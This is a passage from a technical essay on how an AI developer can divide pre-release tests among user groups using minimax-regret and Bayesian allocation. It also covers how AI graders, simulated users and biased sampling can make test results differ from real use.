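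Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, makes each group's sample proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains, this minimizes the variance of the estimated average under a fixed budget. For a joint decision with reweighted results, *n_g* should therefore be proportional to α_g *s_g*. This rule is a short extension of Hu and colleagues' argument, not one of their theorems. When the noise is the same in every group, the rule gives proportional allocation, so the two results agree.

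In the four-group example, the maximum regret of a reweighted joint decision is 0.00170 under proportional allocation, 0.00178 under the minimax-regret allocation and 0.00277 under equal allocation. Compared with the best allocation for each type of decision, regret is less than 5% higher if the developer uses the minimax-regret allocation and then has to make a joint decision, and about 6% higher if it uses proportional allocation and then makes separate decisions. With equal allocation, regret is 63% higher for a joint decision and 33% higher for separate ones. If the developer does not yet know whether it can recognize each group reliably after release, the minimax-regret allocation looks like the better choice, because its total regret is similar to that of proportional allocation and it leaves much less uncertainty about the smallest group.

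These figures do not mean that joint decisions are better than separate ones, because the regret of a joint decision is measured only against the best joint decision. It excludes what users lose because the developer cannot treat groups differently, which may be far larger. In the earlier example of a system that helped 99% of users and seriously harmed 1%, that loss was 0.1 per user, about 60 times the regret from imperfect testing here.

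Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, also used Neyman allocation to estimate a model's benchmark score without grading every answer. They had a smaller model answer each question ten times, sorted the questions into five sets by how much those answers differed in meaning, and used the smaller model's consistency to estimate the noise in each set. On MMLU-Redux, a collection of academic questions, they compared the mean squared error of several allocations with that of choosing questions at random.

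| Allocation across the five sets | Error relative to random choice |
|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 91% |
| Equal | 91% |
| Proportional to the square root of size | 86% |
| Neyman, with estimated noise | 84% |
| Neyman, with true noise | 83% |

Using estimated noise worked almost as well as using the true noise, which is encouraging for developers who have to guess it before testing. However, these sets contain questions of similar difficulty, not groups of people, and the aim is an accurate overall score. That aim suits a joint decision, but an evaluation designed this way could measure the average precisely and provide little information about a small group of users.

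### Protecting the group with the highest regret

A group that makes up 1% of the population counts little toward total welfare, even if its members could lose a great deal. Hu and colleagues also consider a decision maker who wants to minimize the highest regret of any group. Population shares then don't affect how the tests are divided. The best division makes 0.17 × *s_g*/√*n_g* equal for all groups, so *n_g* is proportional to *s_g*², the variance of a test.

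If noise is equal across groups, this means giving each group the same number of tests. In the four-group example, the maximum regret per member is then 0.0034 in every group. For the smallest group, it is 0.009 under the minimax-regret allocation and 0.017 under proportional allocation.

The allocation can be very uneven when noise differs between groups. If *L* rises from 10 to 100 in the smallest group, as before, that group's variance becomes 11 times that of the others. The group then gets 7,857 of the 10,000 tests, though it has only 1% of the users, and each other group gets 714. This makes a mistake about the remaining 99% of users much more likely.

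Hu and colleagues call this criterion egalitarian and link it to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for giving priority to the worst-off. The link is loose, because a group can have low regret and still be badly off. For example, if a system is no use to a group and the developer correctly withholds it, the group's regret is zero. The criterion protects each group from wrong decisions about release, but it doesn't require the developer to build something that helps that group.

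### A COVID-19 vaccine trial

Hu and colleagues illustrate their results with data from a large American trial of an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19. They divide adults into those under 65 (83% of the population) and those 65 or older (17%). The outcome counts severe COVID-19 cases plus severe skin reactions to the injection, with each reaction weighted as either 0.005 or 0.025 of a severe case. Under the rates that the trial reported, both age groups should get the vaccine at the lower weight, but only the older group should at the higher weight.

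The noise levels come from figures available before the trial. Severe COVID-19 was more common among older people, at 2.5% against 0.7%, so their outcomes were almost twice as noisy. Following the trial's own approach, Hu and colleagues set the total at about 9,320 participants, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 60% reduction in severe cases.

The table shows the maximum regret of each allocation, in severe cases or their equivalent per 10,000 people, when a reaction counts as 0.005 of a severe case. The last row and column are not in the paper but follow from the formulas above.

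| Allocation | Under 65 | 65 or older | Separate decisions, total | Separate decisions, worst group | Joint decision, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 6,100 | 3,218 | 4.60 | 9.36 | 3.41 |
| Proportional | 7,734 | 1,584 | 4.94 | 13.34 | 3.51 |
| Proportional to variance | 2,068 | 7,250 | 6.23 | 6.23 | 5.28 |
| Proportional to noise alone | 3,244 | 6,074 | 5.29 | 6.81 | 4.29 |
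| Neyman (share × noise) | 6,736 | 2,584 | 4.64 | 10.44 | 3.37 |

The minimax-regret allocation gives older people 35% of the places, twice their share of the population. It lowers total maximum regret by 7% compared with proportional allocation.

The fourth row, which Hu and colleagues label "Neyman", allocates tests by noise alone and ignores population shares. This is correct when every group counts equally. *Position* (2025), which argues for grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, uses this method to decide how many times to repeat each question on a benchmark where all questions have the same weight. But the two age groups differ greatly in size. Neyman allocation with shares has a maximum regret of 4.64, compared with 5.29 for the version Hu and colleagues use. That is less than 1% above the minimum and almost as good as their own allocation, although they present the Neyman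 approach as clearly worse.

Reweighting also changes their results for joint decisions. They report infinite maximum regret for every allocation except the proportional one. With reweighting, maximum regret is finite for every allocation, and the minimax-regret allocation does slightly better than the proportional one because it accounts for the greater noise among older people.

The regrets given so far are worst cases. Hu and colleagues also calculated expected regret under the rates the trial reported, with separate decisions. The minimax-regret allocation had lower expected regret than the proportional one when a reaction counted as 0.005 of a severe case (0.67 against 0.75), but higher expected regret when a reaction counted as 0.025 (1.16 against 1.07).

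With the weight used in the second result, the vaccine's net effect was about equally large in the two age groups, but harmful for younger adults and beneficial for older ones. Moving from the minimax-regret to the proportional allocation lowers the chance of a wrong decision about younger adults from 9% to 6% and raises it for older adults from 22% to 29%. The proportional allocation does better overall because younger adults are almost five times as numerous. The noise estimates were also too high, especially for older people, but correcting them would lower the minimax-regret allocation's figure only to about 1.12, still above the proportional allocation's. An allocation that protects against the worst case will sometimes do worse than another in the case that actually occurs, so a developer with good evidence about which case that will be could choose a Bayesian allocation instead.

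### Choosing the total number of tests

All these formulas take the total as given. To choose it, a developer can follow Manski and Tetenov and set a largest acceptable regret, ε. For separate decisions, combining this idea with the minimax-regret allocation gives

*N* = (0.17/ε)² × (Σ (α_g *s_g*)^(2/3))³.

In the four-group example, ε = 0.005 requires about 2,620 tests, and halving ε quadruples that number. Manski and Tetenov distinguish this overall target from a stricter one, in which each group must meet the limit separately. Under the stricter target, four groups with a noise of 1 would need 1,156 tests each, or 4,624 in total.

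Medical researchers usually choose a sample large enough for a hypothesis test to detect an effect of a given size 80 or 90% of the time. Manski and Tetenov instead calculated the sample needed to limit maximum regret in a trial of two treatments with two possible outcomes, such as survival or death. Choosing the treatment with the better average result in the trial requires 145 participants per treatment to keep maximum regret at 0.01, or one percentage point of survival. Adopting the new treatment only if it passes a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 3,488 per treatment. The test is so strict that it often rejects treatments that are slightly better, and only a very large sample makes those mistakes rare.

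A conventional power calculation does not guarantee low regret. To detect a difference of five percentage points 80% of the time, a trial needs 1,236 participants per treatment. At that difference, the expected regret is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. But the test misses smaller differences more often, and its maximum regret is 0.0167. Choosing the treatment with the higher sample average gives a lower maximum regret with 145 participants.

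The earlier figure of 488 patients for the melanoma trial comes from a numerical calculation in Manski and Tetenov's *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019). The simple formula gives the same answer. Welfare ranges from 0 to 1 without surgery and from −0.2 to 1 with surgery, which can cause lymphedema, so the variances are at most 0.25 and 0.36. Dividing the acceptable regret of 0.0085 by 0.17 gives a required standard error of 0.05, which takes (0.25 + 0.36)/0.05² = 244 patients per treatment, or 488 in total.

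For a group with a noise of 1, a developer needs about 2,470 tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a net effect of 0.05 with a one-sided significance test at the 5% level. Missing such an effect 20% of the time means an expected regret of 0.01. Keeping expected regret to at most 0.01 whatever the true net effect takes only 289 tests. Much of the reduction comes from treating the two kinds of mistake equally. A developer who thinks wrongful release is worse should choose a *K* above 1 and run more tests.

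The method extends to more than two options, such as releasing, restricting or withholding, but precise results are harder to get. For trials that give each treatment the same number of participants, Manski and Tetenov derive upper bounds on maximum regret. Their bound for three treatments is twice the bound for two, so guaranteeing the same ε takes four times as many participants per treatment. These bounds are very cautious. For two treatments and ε = 0.01, the bound requires 1,840 participants per treatment, while the exact calculation requires 145. The number of options does not affect how the total sample is divided among groups, because minimizing the bound always makes each group's sample proportional to the two-thirds power of the group's size.

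The remaining difficulty is choosing ε. Minimax regret may not determine the total number of tests by itself. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) finds that it gives no useful sample size unless the researcher puts limits on both the effect and the noise, and that the answer can depend heavily on those limits. The paper studies experiments on a finite population, where participants' own outcomes count towards total welfare and a larger experiment leaves fewer people to benefit from its findings.

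Pre-release tests usually involve simulated users or paid testers, so their main cost is money, and the developer can compare the price of another test with what it is worth. Suppose the system in the four-group example will have a million users and the payoffs are per user. One more test lowers the total maximum regret by about one unit at 2,500 tests and about 0.13 units at 10,000, where one unit might be the benefit one person gets from the system. If every test costs $5 and a unit is worth $20, the developer should stop at about 6,400 tests.

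## Whether uncertainty about a group earns it more tests

The minimax-regret formulas give a group more tests when its outcomes are noisier, but not when the developer is more unsure whether release would help or harm it. The noise, *s_g*, measures how much outcomes vary from one conversation to the next. When it is high, a single test gives little information about the group's average outcome. The developer's uncertainty before testing about the net effect of release, τ_g, does not appear in the formulas.

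### Noisy outcomes

Doubling a group's noise gives it 1.6 times as many tests before rescaling if the aim is total welfare, and four times as many if the aim is to protect the group with the highest regret.

Noise has little to do with how well the developer knows a group. Suppose two groups are the same size and *B* = 1 for both. The developer has served the first group for years, and that group's failure rate is surely between 1% and 3%. A failure there costs 50, so the break-even rate is 2% and the noise is 7. The second group is new, and its failure rate could be anything, but a failure there costs only 2, so the noise is 1. With a few hundred tests, the familiar group gets 3.7 times as many as the unfamiliar one, or 49 times as many if the aim is to protect the group with the highest regret.

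Unfamiliarity can still raise the noise figure the developer uses. When a group's noise level is unknown, Hu and colleagues allow an upper bound in its place, and that bound is likely to be higher for an unfamiliar group.

### Ignorance of the net effect

Suppose experience with earlier versions shows that the system fails office workers in 10 to 20% of conversations. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 2, release breaks even at a 50% failure rate, so its net effect on them is between +0.6 and +0.8. Releasing to them is right anywhere in that range, so regret is zero without any tests. In the earlier two-group example, this would free 985 tests for people in acute distress, raising their total from 235 to 1,220 and reducing their maximum regret from 0.078 to 0.034 per conversation. A group that release would certainly harm also needs no tests, because the developer can withhold the system from it with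 zero regret.

A group needs tests only if its effect could be either positive or negative. If it could, the width of the range of possible effects matters only up to a point. The smallest group in the four-group example gets 353 tests, which give a standard error of 0.053. Its regret is highest when the true effect is about 0.75 standard errors from zero, or ±0.04. If *B* = 1 and *L* = 2, these effects correspond to failure rates of 48% and 52%. A developer who thinks the effect could be anywhere within ±0.5 therefore faces the same maximum regret, 0.009, as one who is sure it lies within ±0.04.

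Narrower bounds on a group's effect reduce the number of tests it gets. The argument of Hu and colleagues extends easily to a group whose effect lies between −*b* and +*b*. If *b* is less than 0.75 standard errors, the worst case is an effect at the bound, and the maximum regret is *b* × Φ(−*b*√*n_g*/*s_g*). In the four-group example, bounds of ±0.02 on the smallest group's effect would cut its tests from 353 to 42, and bounds of ±0.01 would cut them to 3. A group therefore needs some uncertainty about its effect to get tests, but if a developer can place the failure rate only to the nearest ten percentage points, more uncertainty would not earn the group more tests.

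### Finding credible bounds

Since bounds can remove a group from testing altogether, the developer needs good grounds for them. Manski recommends starting with what the data show without any assumption about missing outcomes. Suppose the developer could determine the outcome of 70% of conversations with an earlier version of a system, and 1% of those failed. The other 30% might all have failed, or none of them, so the overall failure rate is between 0.7% and 30.7%. If break-even is 2%, the group still needs tests. To rule out a rate above 2% without further assumptions, the developer would have to know the outcome of about 99% of conversations.

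If the unobserved conversations failed as often as the observed ones, the failure rate is exactly 1%. But they could have failed more often, since users who got bad advice may be less likely to come back and report it. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

Weaker assumptions can also help. Manski gives an example of three clinicians whose records put their patients' survival probability between 40 and 70%, 20 and 60%, and 50 and 100%, respectively. If we can credibly assume that all three groups of patients have the same survival probability, that probability must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50 and 60%. A developer could combine records from several earlier versions of a system in the same way, if there were good reason to think the versions failed equally often.

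The developer can also repeat the calculation with several sets of bounds. *Minimax regret and monotone optimality in multiple testing* (2026) does this for the choice of statistical tests in an asthma trial, where a drug might help one subgroup more than other patients. It compares procedures under different limits on the drug's effect outside the subgroup and on how much the effect differs between the subgroup and other patients. With limits of 20 and 80 millilitres on a measure of lung function, reoptimizing one procedure lowers its worst-case regret from 6.8 to 6.2 percentage points. If a developer's allocation changed little across the plausible bounds, the developer would not need to choose one set.

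Doubt about whether tests resemble real use is a separate problem, because running more of the same tests does not reduce it.

### A Bayesian developer

A developer who is willing to use probabilities can describe ignorance more finely. Suppose the prior for a group's net effect is normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, or spread, of σ_g. The developer runs the tests, updates the prior, and releases if the updated mean is positive. Expected regret per member is then

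(σ_g − σ_g²/√(σ_g² + *s_g*²/*n_g*)) / √(2π).

The first term, about 0.4σ_g, is the expected regret without tests when release and withholding look equally good. The second term is the amount by which the tests are expected to reduce that regret. It depends on how far the results are likely to move the developer's estimate away from zero and approaches the first term as the number of tests grows.

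The best division minimizes the sum of these regrets, each weighted by the group's share of users. It has no simple general formula, but it has two simple limits. Tests are plentiful if each group's standard error is much smaller than its prior spread, and scarce if it is much larger. Working out both cases gives

- *n_g* proportional to *s_g*√(α_g/σ_g) when tests are plentiful
- *n_g* proportional to α_g²σ_g⁴/*s_g*² when tests are scarce.

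The table compares the exponents with those for minimax regret without bounds on the effects.

| Criterion | Share of users (α_g) | Noise (*s_g*) | Prior spread (σ_g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, total welfare | 2/3 | 2/3 | none |
| Minimax regret, highest group regret | 0 | 2 | none |
| Bayesian, plentiful tests | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Bayesian, scarce tests | 2 | −2 | 4 |

When tests are plentiful, doubling the prior spread reduces the number of tests a group gets by about 30%. This is because a wide prior puts most of its probability on large effects, whose sign a few tests will reveal, and less on effects close to zero, whose sign takes many tests to find.

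When tests are scarce, doubling a group's spread gives it 16 times as many tests before rescaling. A few tests cannot determine whether a small effect is positive or negative, so they are more useful in groups where a large effect is likely. For the same reason, noisier groups get fewer tests in this case, whereas the minimax-regret formulas give them more.

The next table shows both patterns for the smallest group in the four-group example. In the minimax-regret column, the width is a bound on that group's effect, and the other groups' effects are unrestricted. In the Bayesian column, the width is the group's prior spread, and the other groups have a spread of 0.1.

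| Width | Minimax regret, effect within ±width | Bayesian, prior spread equal to width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 22 |
| 0.02 | 42 | 242 |
| 0.03 | 177 | 490 |
| 0.06 | 353 | 631 |
| 0.1 | 353 | 573 |
| 0.3 | 353 | 373 |
| 0.5 | 353 | 295 |

The rows are not exactly equivalent, because a normal prior allows effects larger than its spread. In both columns, the number of tests rises steeply at first. The minimax-regret number then levels off, while the Bayesian number peaks and falls. For a given number of tests, the Bayesian developer gains most from one more when the prior spread is about 1.4 standard errors.

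A prior mean of zero makes these groups unusually hard to judge. More often, the developer expects release to help. When tests are plentiful, *n_g* is proportional to *s_g*√(α_g*f_g*) for any smooth prior, where *f_g* is the prior probability density at a net effect of exactly zero. A group therefore gets more tests when its effect is more likely to be close to zero. If the developer expects a benefit two standard deviations above zero, doubling the standard deviation while keeping the expected benefit fixed makes an effect near zero more likely and gives the group about 1.5 times as many tests. Widening the prior further adds no more tests, because the density at zero is highest when the standard deviation equals the expected benefit.

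The best argument for testing unfamiliar groups more is probably that harm to them is harder to rule out. A developer may expect the same benefit for two groups but have much more evidence about one of them, so that harm is almost ruled out for that group but remains a real possibility for the other.

### Simulations with two groups

Hu and colleagues also compared their allocation with Bayesian ones. They simulated trials with 1,713 participants from two groups, using a noise of 1 in each arm and a prior spread of 0.1 for each group's effect. When the priors for the two groups were independent, the Bayesian allocation came close to the minimax-regret one. For example, if the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, the formulas above give the smaller group about 28% of the places under both methods.

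The close match depends on the size of the trial. Hu and colleagues chose 1,713 participants so that a conventional test would have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, the same value as the prior spread. In a much larger trial, the smaller group's Bayesian share would approach 33%. With only 100 participants, it would be about 10%, which is half the group's share of the population.

Hu and colleagues also simulated the 100-participant case and found that the Bayesian allocation oversampled the majority. They explain that trying to learn about both groups from so few people can lead to poor decisions for everyone, while concentrating on the larger group makes a good decision likely for most of the population.

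They also tried a prior with a correlation of 0.9 between the two groups' effects. In the larger trial, the Bayesian allocation was then close to proportional, because results from one group also revealed a lot about the other. All the allocations they compared performed about equally well under this prior. In the small trial, the correlation led to even more oversampling of the majority. That allocation would be dangerous if the assumed correlation were wrong, because its expected regret became extremely large under the worst-case prior.

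A significance test can push a small trial even further towards a single group. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld, 2026) models a pilot trial that leads to a larger trial only if its pooled result is statistically significant. The best pilot sample matches the target population when the budget is large, but comes from only one subpopulation when the budget is very small. Including people from a subpopulation with a smaller expected effect would weaken the average result, while the noise depends only on the total number of participants.

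The best subpopulation for such a pilot depends on the size of its expected effect, how well that effect predicts the effect in the later trial and the target population, and the cost of recruiting its members. A developer would face a similar problem if it ran a few dozen tests, pooled the results and required a statistically significant benefit before going further. Li and colleagues ask what a researcher should do when others will judge the results by a significance test, but they do not recommend such tests for this purpose. A developer who can decide separately for each group, without a significance threshold, does not have this reason to test only one group.

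### Taking the prior from earlier studies

The Bayesian results depend heavily on the prior spread the developer chooses. In *Using Prior Studies to Design Experiments*, Zhiheng You (2026) estimates this spread from earlier studies, an approach called empirical Bayes. The method treats each study's true effect as a random draw from a common distribution. The reported effects vary more than the true ones because each contains sampling error, so the method uses the studies' standard errors to separate true variation from error. The resulting distribution becomes the prior for the next experiment.

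You applies this to trials in which the researcher chooses what fraction of each subgroup gets the treatment. The best design depends only on the prior spreads if the researcher wants precise estimates, and only on the prior means if the aim is to help the participants themselves. It depends on both if the aim is to decide whether to adopt the treatment afterwards, as in a release decision. In one application, You treats each school in a Tennessee experiment on class sizes as an earlier study and uses the results to design a trial at a new school.

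An AI developer could treat earlier model releases as the earlier studies. If a group's net effect had been similar in each release, the prior for the next one would be narrow. If it had varied widely, past releases would be a poor guide to the next, and the paper by You finds that the best design then moves towards the one a researcher would use without a prior. The method assumes that the next release resembles a random draw from the same distribution, which is doubtful if the new model has new abilities. It also works best with many earlier studies, and an unfamiliar group has few or none. The developer would have to base that group's prior on other groups, so the number of tests would depend on which groups it considered similar.

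### The objection from implausible worst cases

Critics of minimax regret object that it prepares for states that nobody considers likely. Every minimax-regret rule of the kind discussed here is also the best rule for a Bayesian with the "least favourable" prior, which puts all its probability on worst-case states. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* examines whether a decision maker could still accept those states after seeing the data.

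In one of its examples, taken from Stoye, a trial assigns 1,100 people to two arms by coin flip. By chance, 1,000 go untreated, and 550 of them succeed. Of the 100 who get the treatment, 99 succeed. The success rates differ by 44 percentage points, with a standard error of less than 2 percentage points. Yet the exact minimax-regret rule withholds the treatment, because 1,000 × (0.55 − 0.5) = 50 is more than 100 × (0.99 − 0.5) = 49. Under any least favourable prior, the true difference is 2.3 points in one direction or the other, whatever the trial's results.

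Coin flips would almost never split 1,100 people so unevenly. Another example in the same paper is harder to dismiss. A policymaker has two studies from other populations, each with a standard error of 1. The true effect in the policymaker's own population may differ by up to 2 from that in the first study's population and by up to 1 from that in the second's. The first study's estimate is 5, and the second's is −0.05. The minimax-regret rule uses only the second study and rejects the policy. But the first study points to a benefit of at least 1.04, even after subtracting the possible difference of 2 and the usual margin of error of 1.96.

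The objection also applies to the division of tests. In the four-group example, the smallest group's regret is at least half its maximum only when the true effect is between about 0.011 and 0.086 in either direction. If the effect has a normal prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, this has a 53% chance of happening, so planning for it is sensible. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance falls to 12%, so the objection is strongest for the groups the developer knows least about. For the total, minimax regret also assumes that every group is in its worst case at once, which is even less likely.

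### Narrowing the list of states

One reply is to exclude implausible states before testing, but this helps here only if the developer can rule out small effects, because the worst cases are close to break-even. If the smallest group's effect were known to be at least 0.2 in one direction or the other, that group would need about 190 tests instead of 353. A developer might occasionally know this, for example if it is confident that a system either handles a rare language well or hardly handles it at all, without knowing which. In most cases, a mediocre result is also possible.

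A second reply is to update the list of states after seeing data. Opocher suggests recalculating the worst case using only the states that the first results leave possible, and describes this as a blend of minimax and Bayesian thinking. In what Manski calls as-if optimization, the decision maker computes a confidence region from the data and then minimizes maximum regret as if the true state had to be inside it.

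Suppose the first 100 tests of the smallest group give an average net effect of +0.3 with a standard error of 0.1. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about +0.1 to +0.5. The whole interval is positive, so the developer can release to this group and use the group's remaining 253 tests elsewhere. If the average were +0.1, the interval would run from about −0.1 to +0.3, and the group would still need testing. The drawback of this method is that about one in twenty such intervals does not contain the true effect.

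Updating mainly changes where the developer tests next. If the developer must release to everyone in a group or no one, its release decision stays the same. The confidence interval extends equally far on both sides of the average, so releasing has the smaller maximum regret exactly when the average is positive.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* turns updating into a criterion for choosing the whole procedure in advance. For each possible set of results, the decision maker finds the largest regret over the states that would still be plausible. The best procedure minimizes the average of these regrets. Taking that average requires a probability for each set of results but not for each state, so it requires less than a full prior. A developer may have a good idea of what test results usually look like without being able to assign probabilities to the states. But for an unfamiliar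 group, even the likely test results may be hard to guess.

### Small groups and unfamiliar groups

Under minimax regret, the smallest group in the four-group example gets more than its proportional share of tests because it is small. It would get the same number if the developer had studied it for years, as long as its effect could still be 0.04 on either side of break-even. Small size and unfamiliarity are easy to confuse as reasons for testing a group, because small groups are often unfamiliar too.

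Giving a group extra tests merely because it is unfamiliar can increase total maximum regret. Suppose a developer has 2,000 tests to divide between a familiar group and a new one that are equally large and equally noisy. The effect on each group could be positive or negative, and both ranges of possible effects are wide. The minimax-regret allocation is 1,000 tests for each group. Giving the new group 1,500 and the familiar one 500 would raise their total maximum regret by 12%.

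The new group should get more tests if the developer has reason to think that it is noisier, or that harm is possible there and not in the familiar group. A launch in a new country could meet both conditions even if the country supplied most of the users, because the developer might not know how serious failures would be there and might have no earlier records that rule out a harmful release. Proportional allocation would already give a country with most of the users most of the tests. Minimax regret would give it all the tests if records from other countries were enough to settle the decision for everyone else.

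## When test results differ from real use

A clinical trial measures outcomes in patients, such as whether they caught COVID-19, but a test of an AI system usually records a grader's verdict on a conversation. Often both the grader and the user are AI models. The calculations so far have assumed that the verdict is right on average. If graders miss a third of the failures that matter to a group, more tests will make the developer's estimate more precise but won't correct the error. Graders who look only at effects on the user will also miss harm to other people. Since these errors can be larger for some groups than for others, they affect how many tests each group should get.

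### Graders who do not know the user

The same advice can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested this with general questions about health and personal finance, modelled on Reddit posts. They put the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models at the time. Professionals in healthcare and financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client faced several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 model then graded the safety of the answers on a seven-point scale, both for a generic user and for a client whose profile it was given.

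Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". With a low-vulnerability profile, the score stayed there or rose slightly. For clients with medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell to about 4, while the score for financial advice stayed roughly the same. For highly vulnerable clients, the score fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for all three models and both subjects. The answers were identical, so a developer who relied on the grades given without a profile would have seen no difference between the groups.

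Real users often say something about themselves, which could lead the system to give safer answers. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They chose the facts in two ways, by what regular users said they would mention and by what professionals considered most important for safety, and the two rankings largely agreed. With more facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a grader without the profile.

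Kempermann and colleagues did not check the AI grader against human experts, and a grader that has just read a list of someone's hardships might score an answer too low. This makes the size of the gap uncertain, but its direction is more convincing because it was the same for every model and subject.

### Lenient grading in some languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI graders the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. The graders tended to give higher scores in languages with less training data. Scores were near the top in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic and near the bottom in English, French and Italian. When every language had the same pass mark, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. Two further graders, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, had gaps of 20 and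 33 points on safety questions.

Developers could easily overlook this problem because the usual test of a grader is whether it can pick the better of two answers. The graders were generally good at this, often scoring above 90%. But a grader can rank two answers correctly and still pass both when one should fail. A developer who compares a group's failure rate with a break-even rate needs the pass mark to mean the same thing in every language.

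One remedy is to set a separate pass mark for each language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues warn that people can defeat this by mixing languages, which is a serious problem for a filter on live conversations but matters less in pre-release testing, where the developer chooses the language of each test. Setting the pass marks still takes reliable human grades in every language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist for researchers, and one item is to state which languages they validated their graders in. The need for human grades varies by language. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), AI graders typically agreed with people more than 85% of the time, but did notably worse in Igbo.

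Measurement error can also depend on what users ask about. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found AI graders unreliable at spotting unsafe financial advice, though better at spotting overt harms such as violence. The error could therefore be larger for a group that mainly asks about money than for a group of the same size that asks about something else.

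### Simulated users

Hiring people to hold thousands of test conversations is expensive, so developers often have an AI model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The system being tested completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were more polite and cooperative than the people, and tended to give all the relevant details at once. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

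Test results can differ from real use much more for one group than another. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people from several groups complete 18 online-shopping tasks with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six success rates with simulated users, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. With real users, the success rate was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average was about right for the first group and 11 points too high for the second. Among speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or older, the success rate was 33.4%, though this group had only 22 participants.

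Even for the first group, the overall match was partly luck. Simulated users made the hardest tasks look harder than they were and some moderate ones look easier, and these errors largely cancelled out. Seshadri and colleagues also compared success rates with simulated and real users at each level of difficulty, and found an average gap of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

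Telling a model which group to imitate can introduce stereotypes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked four models to answer survey questions as people with given demographic characteristics. The models exaggerated the differences between groups by a factor of two to four. For example, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. Larger models were no better. A developer who relied on such simulations might restrict a system for one group because of a difference that hardly exists. *VERA-MH* (2026), an evaluation of mental-health chatbots, warns that the risk of stereotyping is higher for users who belong to several groups at once.

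Other evidence is more encouraging. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) simulated members of a Dutch survey panel using their backgrounds and earlier answers. Accuracy was similar across genders, age groups and types of household, but lowest for people with rare patterns of answers and for questions on which people varied widely. If this also holds for conversations, people in acute distress may be harder to simulate than most demographic groups. But both studies used surveys. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) argue that matching people's survey answers does not show that a simulation can predict their behaviour. They recommend checking simulations against behaviour, separately for each group.

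### Biased selection of conversations

Real conversations from an earlier version of the system avoid the problems of simulation, but the developer still has to choose which ones to grade. Human graders often see conversations because someone complained or an automatic filter flagged them. Kawano and colleagues showed how this kind of selection can bias estimates, using a dataset in which people rated language model responses from 1 to 100. Their samples were about twice as likely to include a response that users had rejected as one that users had chosen. As the sample grew, the estimated average rating stayed too low by about the same amount, while the 95% confidence intervals narrowed and contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

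The same kind of bias can reverse a release decision. Suppose a system fails in 1.5% of a group's conversations, with *B* = 1 and *L* = 50 as before, so release brings a net benefit of 0.25 per conversation. If failed conversations are twice as likely as others to reach a grader, the measured failure rate will be about 3%, above the break-even rate of 2%. More tests would only make the developer more confident in withholding a beneficial system. In a group that rarely complains, failures would instead be underrepresented.

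Kawano and colleagues point out that a developer cannot tell how strong the selection was from the graded conversations alone. They recommend random sampling with known probabilities. A developer can still sample a small group more heavily than a large one, as long as selection within each group does not depend on how the conversation went.

### When more tests stop helping

Let *k* be the largest possible gap, in either direction, between the measured net effect and the true one after an unlimited number of tests. Suppose the measured effect is exactly zero. The true effect could be anywhere from −*k* to +*k*. Under the earlier formula for releasing to a fraction of users, the developer would release to half the group, with a maximum regret of *k*/2. Maximum regret therefore cannot fall below *k*/2, however many tests the developer runs.

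A finite number of tests is enough to reach this floor. Montiel Olea and colleagues solved the same problem for a policymaker who relies on a study from another country, which is much like using one group's results for another. In their solution, the policymaker should simply follow the sign of the estimate as long as *k* is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, standard errors. At that point, maximum regret has already fallen to *k*/2. Since the standard error is *s*/√*n*, the developer reaches the floor at

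*n* = (π/2)(*s*/*k*)².

Suppose a good conversation is worth 0.5 and a failure subtracts 1, so the break-even failure rate is 50% and the noise is 0.5. If tests could misstate the failure rate by up to five percentage points (*k* = 0.05), the developer reaches the floor of 0.025 after about 157 tests. The table shows the maximum regret for different numbers of tests, calculated from the same model.

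| Tests | Release if the average is positive | Best possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
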